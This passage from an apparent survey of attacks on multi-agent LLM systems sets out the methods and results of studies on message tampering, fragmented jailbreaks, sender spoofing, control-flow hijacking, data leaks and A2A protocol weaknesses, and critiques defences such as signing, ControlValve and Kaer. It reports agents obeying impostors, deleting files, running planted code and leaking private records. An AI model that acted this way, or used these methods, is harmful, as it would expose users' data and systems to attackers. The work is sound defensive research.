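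A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, plans the attack. It reads the system's task and chooses a harmful goal that fits it. In each round, it picks a target agent and a way to change the message, or leaves the conversation alone. Yan and colleagues trained this planner with Monte Carlo tree search. The search tried different sequences of changes on a simulated system, another model scored their effects, and the planner learned to prefer the better of two actions at the same point. During an attack, each altered message must stay close to the original on two automatic measures, one comparing subject, predicate and object, and the other comparing the texts as a whole.

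A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, checked all the messages for tampering, and its verdicts determined the stealth scores. Across six sets of tasks and three layouts, MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases, with stealth scores of 67.5% to 82.6%. Agent-in-the-Middle succeeded in 47.6% to 84.6% of cases, but its stealth scores were 12.1% to 48.5%.

The success rates are hard to compare because MAST could choose a goal that suited the task. Yan and colleagues also averaged Agent-in-the-Middle's results over three levels of persuasiveness, two of them weaker than its usual setting. The weaker versions should, if anything, have been harder to detect, so the difference in stealth is more reliable than the difference in success rates.

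Most of MAST's success came from training, without which its success rate fell to between 31.9% and 36.3%. A trained planner based on Qwen3 8B reached 72.3% to 84.5%, while untrained GPT-4o, a generally much stronger model, reached 51.2% to 63.7%. Removing the limit on how much a message's meaning could change left the success rate about the same or slightly higher, but cut the stealth score from more than 70% to about 50%.

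### Agents Under Siege: a prompt in fragments

Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Under Siege*, studied an attacker who can enter text through one agent but can't rewrite other agents' messages. The attacker wants to jailbreak a different agent that outsiders can't contact. Each link between agents carries only a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Messages arrive in an unpredictable order, and some links filter out harmful text. The attacker knows part of the layout and the type of model the target uses.

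The attack starts by finding routes for the prompt. Khan and colleagues treat the text as a flow through a network and minimise

Σ G(u,v) · f(u,v),

where f(u,v) is the number of tokens sent from agent u to agent v, and G(u,v) is the risk of detection on that link. No link may carry more than its capacity. Suppose an 80-token prompt can take an unfiltered route with room for 50 tokens and a filtered one with room for 60. The safest plan sends 50 by the unfiltered route and the remaining 30 past the filter.

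The fragments then have to work in whatever order they arrive. Five fragments can arrive in 5! = 120 orders, so an optimiser adjusts their wording until the harmful answer becomes likely on average across these orders. Sampling only some of the orders saves time, but sampling too few makes the attack less successful. It succeeded 56% of the time with 64 sampled orders and 17% with 32.

On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the full method succeeded against Llama 2 7B in 72.6% of cases. A standard optimised jailbreak succeeded in 1.7%, and a plain request never worked. The gap was smaller against Mistral 7B, at 81.2% to 32.4%. Systems in which all agents were linked were the most vulnerable, at about 78%, and chains the least, at about 60%. He and colleagues found the opposite for biology questions. Alternative paths help a fragmented prompt get through, whereas Agent-in-the-Middle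 works better when no other agent can contradict the victim.

All the target models were small, with at most nine billion parameters. The experiments also compared only methods of attacking multi-agent systems, so they show the value of designing a prompt for fragmentation but not that the target would have been safer on its own.

### Conjunctive attacks: harmless parts

A filter that examines one message at a time can miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied an attacker who writes a user request containing a trigger phrase and hides an addition in the prompt template of one outside agent. A client agent splits the request into segments and sends each to an outside agent. The attack activates only if the segment with the trigger reaches the compromised agent.

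In the simulation, the compromised agent specialises in account queries. An account-related segment reaches it with probability α, and the trigger raises this to α + ρ, capped at 1. Segments on other subjects never reach it. If α is 0.3 and ρ is 0.4, an account query with the trigger reaches the agent 70% of the time. If the hidden template then works in 90% of those cases, the attack succeeds 63% of the time. The attacker improves these odds by choosing where to put the trigger and the template, and by increasing ρ.

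Arif and colleagues tested three small open models in star, chain and branching layouts. With this optimisation, the attacks' average success rate across the layouts rose from 23–33% to 60–65%. Several filters for harmful prompts, including versions of Llama Guard, detected the optimised attacks much less reliably than the simple ones.

The design leaves some doubt about how far this applies to real systems. Arif and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the router, yet they let the attacker set ρ, which is part of the router's behaviour. In practice, the attacker would have to influence the router through the trigger's wording. They counted an attack as successful when the compromised agent produced a marker string, which is a weaker test than a harmful action. The parts were also not always harmless on their own. In the optimised chain layouts, the template activated without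 the trigger in 20% to 50% of runs, although the text describes such activations as near zero.

### When the sender is only a name

An attacker may be able to forge messages on a message bus without intercepting any. Each post usually carries the sender's name in a text field next to the content. If the software accepts whatever name the poster supplies, anyone who can post can write as the supervisor. The receiving model then gets an order under the supervisor's name, with no other evidence of who wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of spoofing, in which attackers alter metadata fields that dashboards and agent protocols treat as authoritative. A safer bus ignores the supplied name and labels each post with the account the poster used to log in.

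Even then, the agent has to check the right field. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 collection of case studies, a person on the chat platform Discord changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent checked the account's user ID and detected the deception. When the same person opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. The agent could not see the earlier conversation from the new channel, so its earlier detection did not carry over.

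Other systems identify an agent by its place in the workflow. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that when a call to an agent fails, the supervisor tries again and accepts whatever program answers in that position. In their simulated pipeline of ten agents, impostors got later agents to accept and forward false content in 76% to 78% of runs, whether the agents used GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The impostors harmed final answers less than the other attacks they tested, because reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content.

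Bappy and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the architecture, because three different models gave similar results. That is plausible, but they tested only one architecture, so their experiment can't show how much a different design would have helped.

### The Moltbook database

An error at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed an entire message bus in early 2026. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. A key of this type can safely be public if the database has rules limiting what the key can do. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone on the internet could read and write every table.

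The researchers could read the access tokens of 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords or keys for other services. With an agent's token, an intruder could post and send messages as that agent. The researchers also changed the text of an existing post to confirm that they could write to the database. An outsider could do all of this without controlling any of the models behind the agents.

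Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's first repair secured the table of tokens, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44, and the last repair came at 01:00. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the data before then. The incident shows that outsiders could edit posts, but Wiz did not test whether agents would obey instructions in an altered post.

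Even without the leak, an account's name on Moltbook was little evidence of who or what was posting. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and the site could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

### Signing one message

A digital signature ties a message to a key instead of a name. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising what agents do, describes a signature scheme for users' messages that would also work for a supervisor's orders. The sender signs its own identifier, the session, a hash of the content, a random number called a nonce, and the time. The receiver checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, that the signature matches the fields, and that it has not seen the nonce before.

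Suppose the supervisor signs an order to email the price difference to the accounts office. An attacker in the channel can try the following:

| Attacker's action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Change the email address | The content no longer matches the signed hash |
| Write a new order in the supervisor's name | The attacker has no key to sign it |
| Resend the order after two minutes | The signature and time are valid, but the nonce is not new |
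| Resend it after twenty minutes | The time is too old |
| Resend it with a new nonce and time | The signature no longer matches |
| Delete the order | There is no message to check |
| Read the order | The checks pass, because signing hides nothing |

The nonce stops an attacker from repeating an order during the five minutes before its timestamp expires. The executor can then delete the nonce, so it doesn't have to keep a record of every message it has ever received. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, points out that a receiver that keeps no record of nonces may go on accepting a captured message forever. The protocol also keeps a separate record for each combination of key and agent name, because two organisations may use the same name for different agents.

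The nonce stops a second delivery of the same message, but a careless supervisor might sign the same order twice with different nonces. To prevent the order from being carried out twice, *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) adds a rule that an honest agent carries out each numbered step of a task only once. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step, anyone who holds both can use the signatures to prove that it misbehaved.

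*aiAuthZ* uses a secret that sender and verifier share, so the verifier could forge a message too. A public-key signature avoids this because the verifier needs only the public key. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity. Ordinary TLS usually authenticates only the server, so the client presents a token, which an attacker may steal and reuse. But mutual TLS protects only one connection at a time. If a message passes through an intermediate agent, that agent can change it undetected before sending it on, unless the message carries the original sender's signature.

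That signature covers the message's exact bytes, so both sides need to encode the message in the same fixed way. Otherwise, a genuine message would fail verification if an intermediary reordered its fields. Lun and colleagues add that creating, storing and replacing keys is a burden for systems with many owners, and that agents are prone to leaking information they hold. Signed agent cards don't remove this work, since they authenticate an agent's description and not its later messages.

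### A valid signature from a deceived agent

Suppose an attacker plants a new address for the accounts office on the supplier's page. The reader puts the address in its report, and the supervisor copies it into the order and signs. The order has a valid signature, a current timestamp and a new nonce because the supervisor did write it, so it correctly passes every check and the executor sends the figures to the attacker.

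Attacks on the channel can produce the same result if some links lack signatures. Suppose only the last link in a chain of three agents is signed. The attacker alters the first agent's message to the second, which then signs the reply the attacker wanted. A signature on the first link would have exposed the change. Signatures can stop Agent-in-the-Middle, but only if every agent signs and the attacker has no keys. They also don't verify claims of authority made in the text.

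Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that an authenticated connection doesn't show whether a delegated order fits the task the agent is authorised to perform. They propose adding zero-knowledge proofs, which let a sender prove that a message meets a stated policy without revealing the message. A false or malicious message that meets the policy would still pass. Their paper presents a design but no experiment.

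A record of provenance could help more. If the executor knew that the address came from a web page, it could ask a person to confirm it. But the supervisor writes a new message each time, and the software can't easily tell which sources influenced it. To be cautious, the software could list everything the supervisor has read as a possible source, but after a few web pages this would mark nearly every order as untrusted.

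### Four defences on six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested message signing alongside three other defences. Their system analysed financial documents with a supervisor and five workers for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 kinds of injection, with 50 texts for each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role, and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

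The first defence signed each message and attached a record of its origin. Filters at the entrance and exit of every agent checked the format and length of messages and looked for instructions. Access rules limited each agent to the tools for its role, and a separate monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication. The table gives the success rates by the route of the attack:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Supervisor's coordination |
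|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. The 31.2% figure agrees with the rates for the individual attacks, but the rates in the table's final row average about 3.2%, not 4.2%, when weighted by the number of attacks on each route. This discrepancy doesn't change the general result.

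The 91% reduction in injection between agents is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy say it occurs because an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting instructions. But their attacker controls only content, and in one of the attacks that signing supposedly prevents, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. That agent has a valid key and would sign the output as usual. If the reduction is real, it may come from how receivers used the provenance records, or from test attacks that arrived as unsigned messages. The experiment did not test signing and provenance separately, so it can't show where the reduction came from.

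The filters reduced injection through tool outputs by 78% but had no effect on injection through messages between agents. This is also odd, because the filters checked every message entering or leaving an agent.

Paul and Nandy also used the same 50 texts for each attack after adding the defences. They warn that an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better, and cite a review in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. All three models date from 2024. The filters wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

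The study didn't test a single-agent version of the system, so it can't show whether splitting the work between agents made injection easier. Before the added defences, injection succeeded most often through tool outputs, at 43%, compared with 31% through messages between agents. A single agent that reads the same documents is also exposed to injection through tool outputs.

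## From March 2025: hijacking a supervisor through its workers' reports

Agent-in-the-Middle works only if the attacker can rewrite messages between agents. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues described an attack that doesn't need this access and works even if none of the agents is malicious. The attacker puts text on a web page or in a file that a worker will open. The worker reports the problem it found there, and the supervisor tries to solve it by calling an agent that can do damage.

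### A false error and an accurate report

Supervisors rewrite their plans when something goes wrong. For example, when the reader reported that an invoice was missing, the supervisor tried another folder. The attack fakes a problem of this kind.

Suppose the attacker controls the supplier's price page and replaces the prices with what looks like an error message. It says that the reader lacks permission to open the price file and that running some code supplied on the page will fix this. The attack then takes four steps:

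1. The supervisor tells the reader to open the page, as the user's task requires.
2. The reader finds the error message. It has no tool for running code, so it reports that it couldn't get the prices and passes on the suggested fix.
3. The supervisor looks for a way around the obstacle. One of its workers can run code, so it orders the executor to apply the fix.
4. The executor runs the code because the order came from its supervisor.

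The attacker's code now has the same access as the executor. The reader agent described the page accurately, but the supervisor received a claim from the page as a status report, the kind of message it uses to decide what to do next. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering because the attacker's text gains credibility when an agent passes it on.

They define the attack using the directed graph of agents and an action trace, the ordered list of what the agents did during a run. A normal run might have the trace

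(a₁, …, aₖ, aₖ₊₁, …, aₙ).

If an agent reads the hostile content at step k, a successful attack gives

(a₁, …, aₖ, b₁, …, bₘ),

where the actions b serve the attacker. The run starts normally, and the attacker's actions replace its suffix, the part after step k. In the example, the normal trace is "open the price page, open the invoice, email the difference", and the hijacked one is "open the price page, run the attacker's code". The name control-flow hijacking comes from ordinary software security, where it means making a running program jump to instructions of the attacker's choosing.

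This definition would also fit a single agent with a browser and a tool for running code, since an attacker could replace the end of that agent's trace too.

### The original results

Triedman and colleagues attacked systems built with the frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. AutoGen offers several supervisors, including Magentic-One, which keeps the task ledger described earlier. The hostile text reached the agents through web pages, local files, images and audio.

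For attacks through web pages, the first version of the paper gives average success rates across models of 45% to 64%, depending on the supervisor. The abstract of a later version gives 58% to 90%, for systems running on GPT-4o only. The first version already contained the same range for GPT-4o, so the attack had not become stronger. The GPT-4o figures are also easier to interpret, because the printed averages do not match the plain means of the results for the individual models. Each figure is based on 60 runs, so a rate of 58% could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Some combinations of model and supervisor had a success rate of 100%.

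Injection attacks from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems. The new attack also succeeded in some cases where an agent had refused to perform a harmful action or had recognised the text as unsafe. A refusal normally ends an attack on a lone agent, but in a team it is reported to the supervisor, which may treat it as a failed step and give the work to another worker. That worker receives a new instruction and may not be told why the first one refused.

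### pajaMAS: variations on the attack

In July 2025 the security company Trail of Bits released pajaMAS, a set of small demonstrations built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The simplest recreates the original target, with a supervisor, a web-reading agent and a code-running agent. But in this version the web-reading agent hands the work directly to the code-running agent, because the kit gives agents a tool for transferring control. A designer may therefore think every order passes through the supervisor when the framework lets agents bypass it.

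In another demonstration, the hostile page gets the web-reading agent to save a false user preference, which says that code found on web pages should go straight to the code-running agent without confirmation. The attack happens later, when the user asks about a different page that contains code.

Trail of Bits then combined this false preference with private data. The web-reading agent opened a page of medical records and later a page with an unfinished program. It filled in the program with the records and passed it on, and the code-running agent ran it, sending the records to the attacker. Putting the code-running agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, would not prevent this if the sandbox could still reach the internet.

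In a third variation, the code-running agent creates and serves a web page, which the web-reading agent then opens as if it were outside content. The page saves the false preference and keeps the system compromised for later tasks.

The company also hid an instruction in the last part of a web address, after the # sign. A model in the system checked text from the web for attacks, but the designers had assumed that hostile text would come only from pages, so the instruction in the address got past the check. Trail of Bits concludes that the software coordinating the agents should do the checking, and should test a chain of commands before carrying it out, without relying on a language model. The article gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show which attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

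### OMNI-LEAK: from public data to private records

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who wants data and doesn't need to run code. In their system, a supervisor directs a database agent, which answers questions by writing database queries, and a notification agent, which sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private table with their Social Security numbers. If the user isn't allowed to see the private table, the database agent can't open it or even learn that it exists.

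The attacker has no access to the private table but can add text to the public one, for instance through a complaint form whose entries the company stores automatically. The attack begins when a user with full access asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the planted text and uses that user's permission to fetch the Social Security numbers. In its answer, it tells the supervisor to send the list to the attacker's address, and the supervisor passes this instruction to the notification agent.

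The access control works correctly throughout, as it did when Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. Unlike the false error, this attack works only if the database agent obeys the planted text rather than just reporting it.

The team wrote ten attack texts, each in a version that used the structure of the database and a version that didn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes and repeated every combination ten times, which makes 3,000 runs per model. They report the expected number of queries before a leak,

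E = total runs / successful runs, rounded up,

so an E of 20 means that about one query in 20 leaks the data. When the attacker didn't know the structure of the database, E was 7 to 9 for GPT-4.1 mini, 14 to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 to 56 for GPT-4.1, depending on the size of the database. The attack never worked in this setting on o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. These figures average all ten texts, and an attacker could choose the best one. Against GPT-4.1, a text that combined several tactics needed only 10 to 17 queries, whereas texts that demanded a fixed output format almost never worked.

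Naik and colleagues point out that even one leak in 500 queries could expose the data within five days at a company of 100 people. That assumes one query per person per day. It also assumes that everyone has access to the private table and that every query retrieves the planted text, so a leak would take longer at most companies.

They also compared a single agent with a team, which few studies of these attacks do, by testing the database agent alone and under a supervisor. Because the database agent couldn't send email, they changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table. The results table gives the range of E across the three database sizes, and a lower E means an easier attack.

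| Model | Database agent alone | Database agent under a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| o4-mini | 250 or no leak | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leak | 78–500 |

Adding a supervisor made leaks more frequent with both GPT-4.1 models and somewhat less frequent with Gemini. The o4-mini figures, and most of those for Claude Sonnet 4, are probably based on only one or two leaks each, so we can conclude little from them. Naik and colleagues conclude that a model's safety as a single agent doesn't predict its safety in a team, or the reverse. Their results don't support a general rule that teams are weaker than single agents.

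A team made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4 agents never leaked data by email. When Claude Sonnet 4 remained the supervisor but its workers ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the data leaked about once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the supervisor didn't see the text that might have made it suspicious.

### Tests on newer models

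Success rates have changed considerably with newer models. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested an attack that leads a team of web-browsing agents from one hostile site to a second, which holds the main payload. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude 4.6. Claude 4.6 warned about the suspicious instructions in 92% of runs and never reached the second site.

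Each of these rates comes from 36 runs, some with extra warnings in the agents' role descriptions. The warnings stopped almost every attack on Claude 4.5 but left the GPT models vulnerable. The GPT teams also gave no sign when they resisted an attack, so their operators would not have known about the attempt. The study tested the attack only on teams of agents.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-One on still newer models. One worker was malicious and added an instruction to every reply. The attacker had 14 possible goals, such as changing the user's task, ending it early or getting another agent to run a harmful script. The attacks succeeded in 65% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% with the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra and 50% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 83% of the relevant runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, another agent ran a planted script for sending files to an outside address.

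These attacks give the attacker a stronger starting position than the original attack, which works only if an honest worker passes on what it reads. They show that a modern supervisor still trusts a worker's report too readily, but they don't show that a hostile web page would lead a worker to write such a report.

### A careful supervisor with a careless reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when an honest but weaker worker reads the hostile content. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 supervised workers running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol supervised GPT-5.6 Terra.

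The agents answered questions about invented facts by searching a folder of records. The researchers left the correct record in place and added forged ones that contradicted it. Each forgery contained two clues that it was fake: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The table shows how many of 180 answers changed from right to wrong for two of the forgeries.

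| Product and forgery | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | Stronger model with weaker worker | Stronger model with equal worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note signed by an archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, note signed by an archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did little harm when the worker was as capable as the supervisor. When the worker was weaker, the team made many more mistakes than the stronger model did alone, but fewer than the weaker model did alone. Wang and Mannby say that the weakest agent determines the safety of the whole system. Their results with five forged documents don't quite fit this, since the team avoided nearly half of the weaker model's errors.

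The difference also depends on whether the stronger model can detect the forgery. When the researchers removed both clues from a forged correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 cases when reading alone and in 173 when delegating. Even with the clues, GPT-5.6 Sol reading alone accepted that notice in 172 of 180 cases. The paper's headline figure of two errors in 1,080 trials for supervisors reading alone leaves out these cases.

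Judging from Claude Code's logs, delegation seems to hide the clues because workers often leave them out of their reports. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the missing origin in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of the 180. Opus then accepted the false answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report gave no warning. It also did so in 21 of the 96 cases where the report did warn it, so the supervisor was at fault too. Missing warnings may not fully explain the errors, because with the archivist's note they did not predict which answers would be wrong.

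The attack did not work in a code repository, where the agents could easily check a claim against the original. In the folder of records, simple precautions helped. In a smaller test, the supervisor was wrong in 15 of 40 cases without them, and in one of 40 when told the records might be unreliable. It made no errors when it had to read the record itself.

These experiments measured wrong answers rather than harmful actions, and the researchers made the supervisor delegate. Still, the experiments isolate a weakness that the original attack also exploits. A supervisor that relies on a report can miss evidence it would have noticed in the source.

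### How new the threat is

Triedman and colleagues describe control-flow hijacking as a different threat from indirect prompt injection, because it worked on systems whose individual agents resisted such injections. Trail of Bits calls it a variant of prompt injection that targets the flow of control between agents. Paul and Nandy also classify attacks through the supervisor or through messages between agents as kinds of prompt injection.

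The broader classification is more convincing, because the attack still depends on text planted in content that a model reads. The earlier injections differed from this attack in their wording as well as in their path through the system, so their low success rate doesn't prove otherwise. A better test would be to show the same false error to a single agent that can both open the page and run the code. If that agent ran the code as often as the multi-agent system did, the disguise would explain the attack's success better than the presence of several agents.

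Current models do not consistently resist ordinary injections either. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that, on legal tasks, indirect injections succeeded in 58.1% of cases against an agent running on GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against one running on Claude Opus 4.6. Near-zero success rates depend on the models, tasks and attack texts involved.

Triedman and colleagues identified an effective new form of injection. An ordinary injection is a command to do something else, whereas theirs uses a false error to give the supervisor a reason to do something harmful as part of the user's task. Wang and Mannby similarly found that direct instructions to automated readers failed in every system where they tried them, while forged records often worked. A filter that looks only for commands may therefore miss the more dangerous text. Testing each worker alone can also miss the attack, because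 the worker that reads the injected text may never do anything wrong.

### Why checking the purpose of each step is not enough

Marking or screening untrusted text has helped little. In the coding tests of *ACIArena* (2026), attackers hijacked an AutoGen system in 92.8% of cases. The rate was 95.6% when special characters marked where outside text began and ended, and 96.4% when a small model trained to detect injections was used. Protecting each agent separately can also fail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) used a database entry to hijack three agents that each had a defence called CaMeL.

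In an alignment check, another language model judges whether each step the system is about to take serves the user's goal. In October 2025 Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, now working with Wagle, reported attacks that got past such checks and proposed an alternative called ControlValve.

The false error shows why an alignment check can fail. The user wants the supplier's prices, and according to the report, running the code will make them available, so running it appears to serve the user's goal. If the checker is given only the supervisor's order, it can't tell that the code came from the page. A much stricter checker might stop the attack, but it might also stop the supervisor from looking for a missing invoice in another folder, because that step also departs from the original plan to complete the task.

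### ControlValve: fixing the permitted sequences in advance

ControlValve sets its limits before the agents start work, using only the user's task. As Mallick and colleagues describe it, the system first writes a grammar, a set of rules for which agents may act and in what order. A language model then writes rules about the instructions each agent may receive, including where the contents of those instructions may come from. A call to an agent goes ahead only if it satisfies both the grammar and these rules. If a call fails this check, the supervisor can choose a different agent, but only one that the grammar allows.

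For the invoice task, the grammar might be R⁺E, meaning one or more calls to the reader (R) followed by one call to the executor (E). An attack that calls the executor before the reader would break this rule. But the false error appears after the first call to the reader, when the grammar already permits a call to the executor, so the hostile code could run as part of the valid sequence RE. To stop it, the system also needs a rule that the executor may only calculate the difference and email it to the accounts office.

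Mallick and colleagues measured the two parts of ControlValve separately and compared them with their own system, Kaer. Their benchmark has 14 tasks in which something unexpected forces a change of plan. For each system and model, they ran 820 attacks and 70 harmless trials. In each cell, the first number is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of harmless tasks completed.

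| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 65% / 91% | 52% / 79% | 50% / 84% |
| ControlValve, grammar only | 58% / 76% | 41% / 69% | 40% / 56% |
| ControlValve, grammar and rules | 30% / 54% | 20% / 34% | 21% / 54% |
| Kaer | 8% / 64% | 12% / 66% | 20% / 41% |

Restricting the order of the agents reduced the attack success rate by only 7 to 11 percentage points. Adding the rules about the agents' instructions reduced it by another 19 to 28 points, but with the GPT models these rules also blocked many legitimate changes of plan. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the complete system finished only about a third of the harmless tasks.

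This benchmark is a hard test for ControlValve, since every task depends on something nobody could have foreseen when writing the rules. In some of the attacks, a malicious worker also persuades the supervisor to stop early or leave out an agent, and rules that examine each new instruction don't detect a missing one. ControlValve did much better against the kind of harm in the original attack. With GPT-5.6 Sol, agents under ControlValve ran the two planted scripts in 0% and 1% of runs, compared with 6% and 7% under Kaer and more than 80% without a defence.

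### Kaer: limiting what a worker can report

Kaer lets the plan change during the task but prevents workers from explaining failures in their own words. A worker that can't finish chooses from a fixed list of reasons, such as "access denied" or "information not found". The planner sees the reason but no text from the worker. It can change the plan through seven operations, including repeating a step, giving it to another agent and adding a new step. Software then checks that the new plan gives agents only the tools they may use and sends their outputs only to permitted recipients.

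In the invoice example, the reader could report "access denied", but the planner would never receive the code that supposedly fixes the problem, or the information that a file with a similar name is in another folder. Many of the tasks Kaer couldn't complete depended on telling the planner where a worker had found the missing data. Allowing free-text failure reports raised the share of tasks completed with GPT-5.6 Sol from 64% to 74%, but it also raised the share of successful attacks from 8% to 24%.

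With Kaer, a malicious worker can also report success and put its instruction in the result, which goes directly to the next worker. Attacks that tried to run a planted script this way succeeded more than half the time with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A worker can also do nothing and report that it has finished. That succeeded in 34% of the relevant runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, although Magentic-One caught it every time because its supervisor reads every reply.

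Mallick and colleagues therefore added a model that checks each successful result against the instruction the worker received. If this model rejects a result, the planner still receives only a reason from the fixed list. In a test where the malicious worker always claimed success, the check cut the attack success rate from about 13% to 3% with both GPT models. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the check rejected the malicious worker's result and the planner gave the work to another agent, as the attacker intended.

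## From April 2025: attacks on discovery and sessions in agent protocols

Control-flow hijacking needs a worker that opens a hostile page. With the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), attackers can instead set up fake outside agents that a supervisor may give work to. Security testers demonstrated such an attack in April 2025. Later attacks exploited other steps of the exchange, and each relies on something the protocol doesn't check at that step.

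### An A2A exchange, step by step

Suppose the firm from the invoice example wants a shipping quote and lets its supervisor request one from a freight company's agent. In A2A, the supervisor is the client and the freight company's agent is the remote agent.

The client starts by fetching the remote agent's card, usually from a fixed path on the company's website, though it can also use a registry or its own settings. Ghumare explains that the card is public because a new client has to read it before it has any credentials. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the provider's name, the accepted credentials and any signature are optional. The remote agent's owner writes everything on the card.

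The client then chooses an agent. A2A doesn't define what any skill means, so a skill such as "freight quotes" is only a label with a description and some tags. The client therefore has to match tasks to agents using a language model or a routing table that its developers write. Ghumare adds that A2A has no standard registry, so the developers also have to decide which catalogues of agents to trust.

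The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production and requires the remote agent to authenticate every request, but it only recommends that the client check the remote agent's TLS certificate. Even a valid certificate shows only that the client has reached the owner of a particular domain, who may be dishonest.

The client sends a message with its request, and the remote agent can answer at once or create a task with an identifier. The remote agent has to check what each caller is allowed to see, because knowing the identifier should not be enough to read the task. It should also give the same reply for a task that doesn't exist and a task the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise, an attacker could try many identifiers and learn which ones are real.

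The two agents can then exchange several messages. If the remote agent needs more information, it sets the task's state to "input required" and asks a question. In the specification's example, a flight-booking agent asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The client replies using the same task identifier, and the remote agent may ask again.

Another state, "authorisation required", lets the remote agent request a credential or an approval. The client can pass this request up to the agent or person it works for. The credential should be sent through a separate channel, since every agent in the chain could read it if it were included in the messages. The state grants no permission by itself, and a credential supplied during one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages. When the work is finished, the remote agent sends the result and marks the task as completed, which closes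 it to further messages.

| Step | What the protocol lets someone verify | What the client takes on trust | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the card | The card's signature, if it has one and the client checks it | The name, skills and address | A substituted card |
| Choose an agent | Nothing | That the description is true and contains no instructions | Exaggerated skills or hidden instructions |
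| Authenticate | The client's credentials, and the remote agent's certificate if the client checks it | That the domain belongs to an honest company | A lookalike agent |
| Open a task | That the caller may see this task | That the remote agent uses the data only for the task | Data theft or a false answer |
| Exchange turns | That the task is still open | That each question or request serves the task | Session smuggling |

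### Card signatures are still optional

A2A added a field for signatures in version 0.3, in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to create and check them. Signing is still voluntary. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026), cards may carry signatures, and clients should verify any that are present. In AG2, a framework that supports A2A, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. A freight company could therefore sign its card correctly and still gain nothing if clients don't check the signature.

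As with signed messages, the software puts a card into a fixed form before signing it. The rules for this form distinguish an omitted field from one explicitly set to its default value. A client that checks the signature will detect if an attacker has changed the address on the card to send tasks to another computer.

An attacker who can replace the whole card can simply delete the signature. A client that checks signatures only when they are present would accept the unsigned copy. The signature-checking function in A2A's Python toolkit reports an error if the signature is missing, but developers have to choose to use it.

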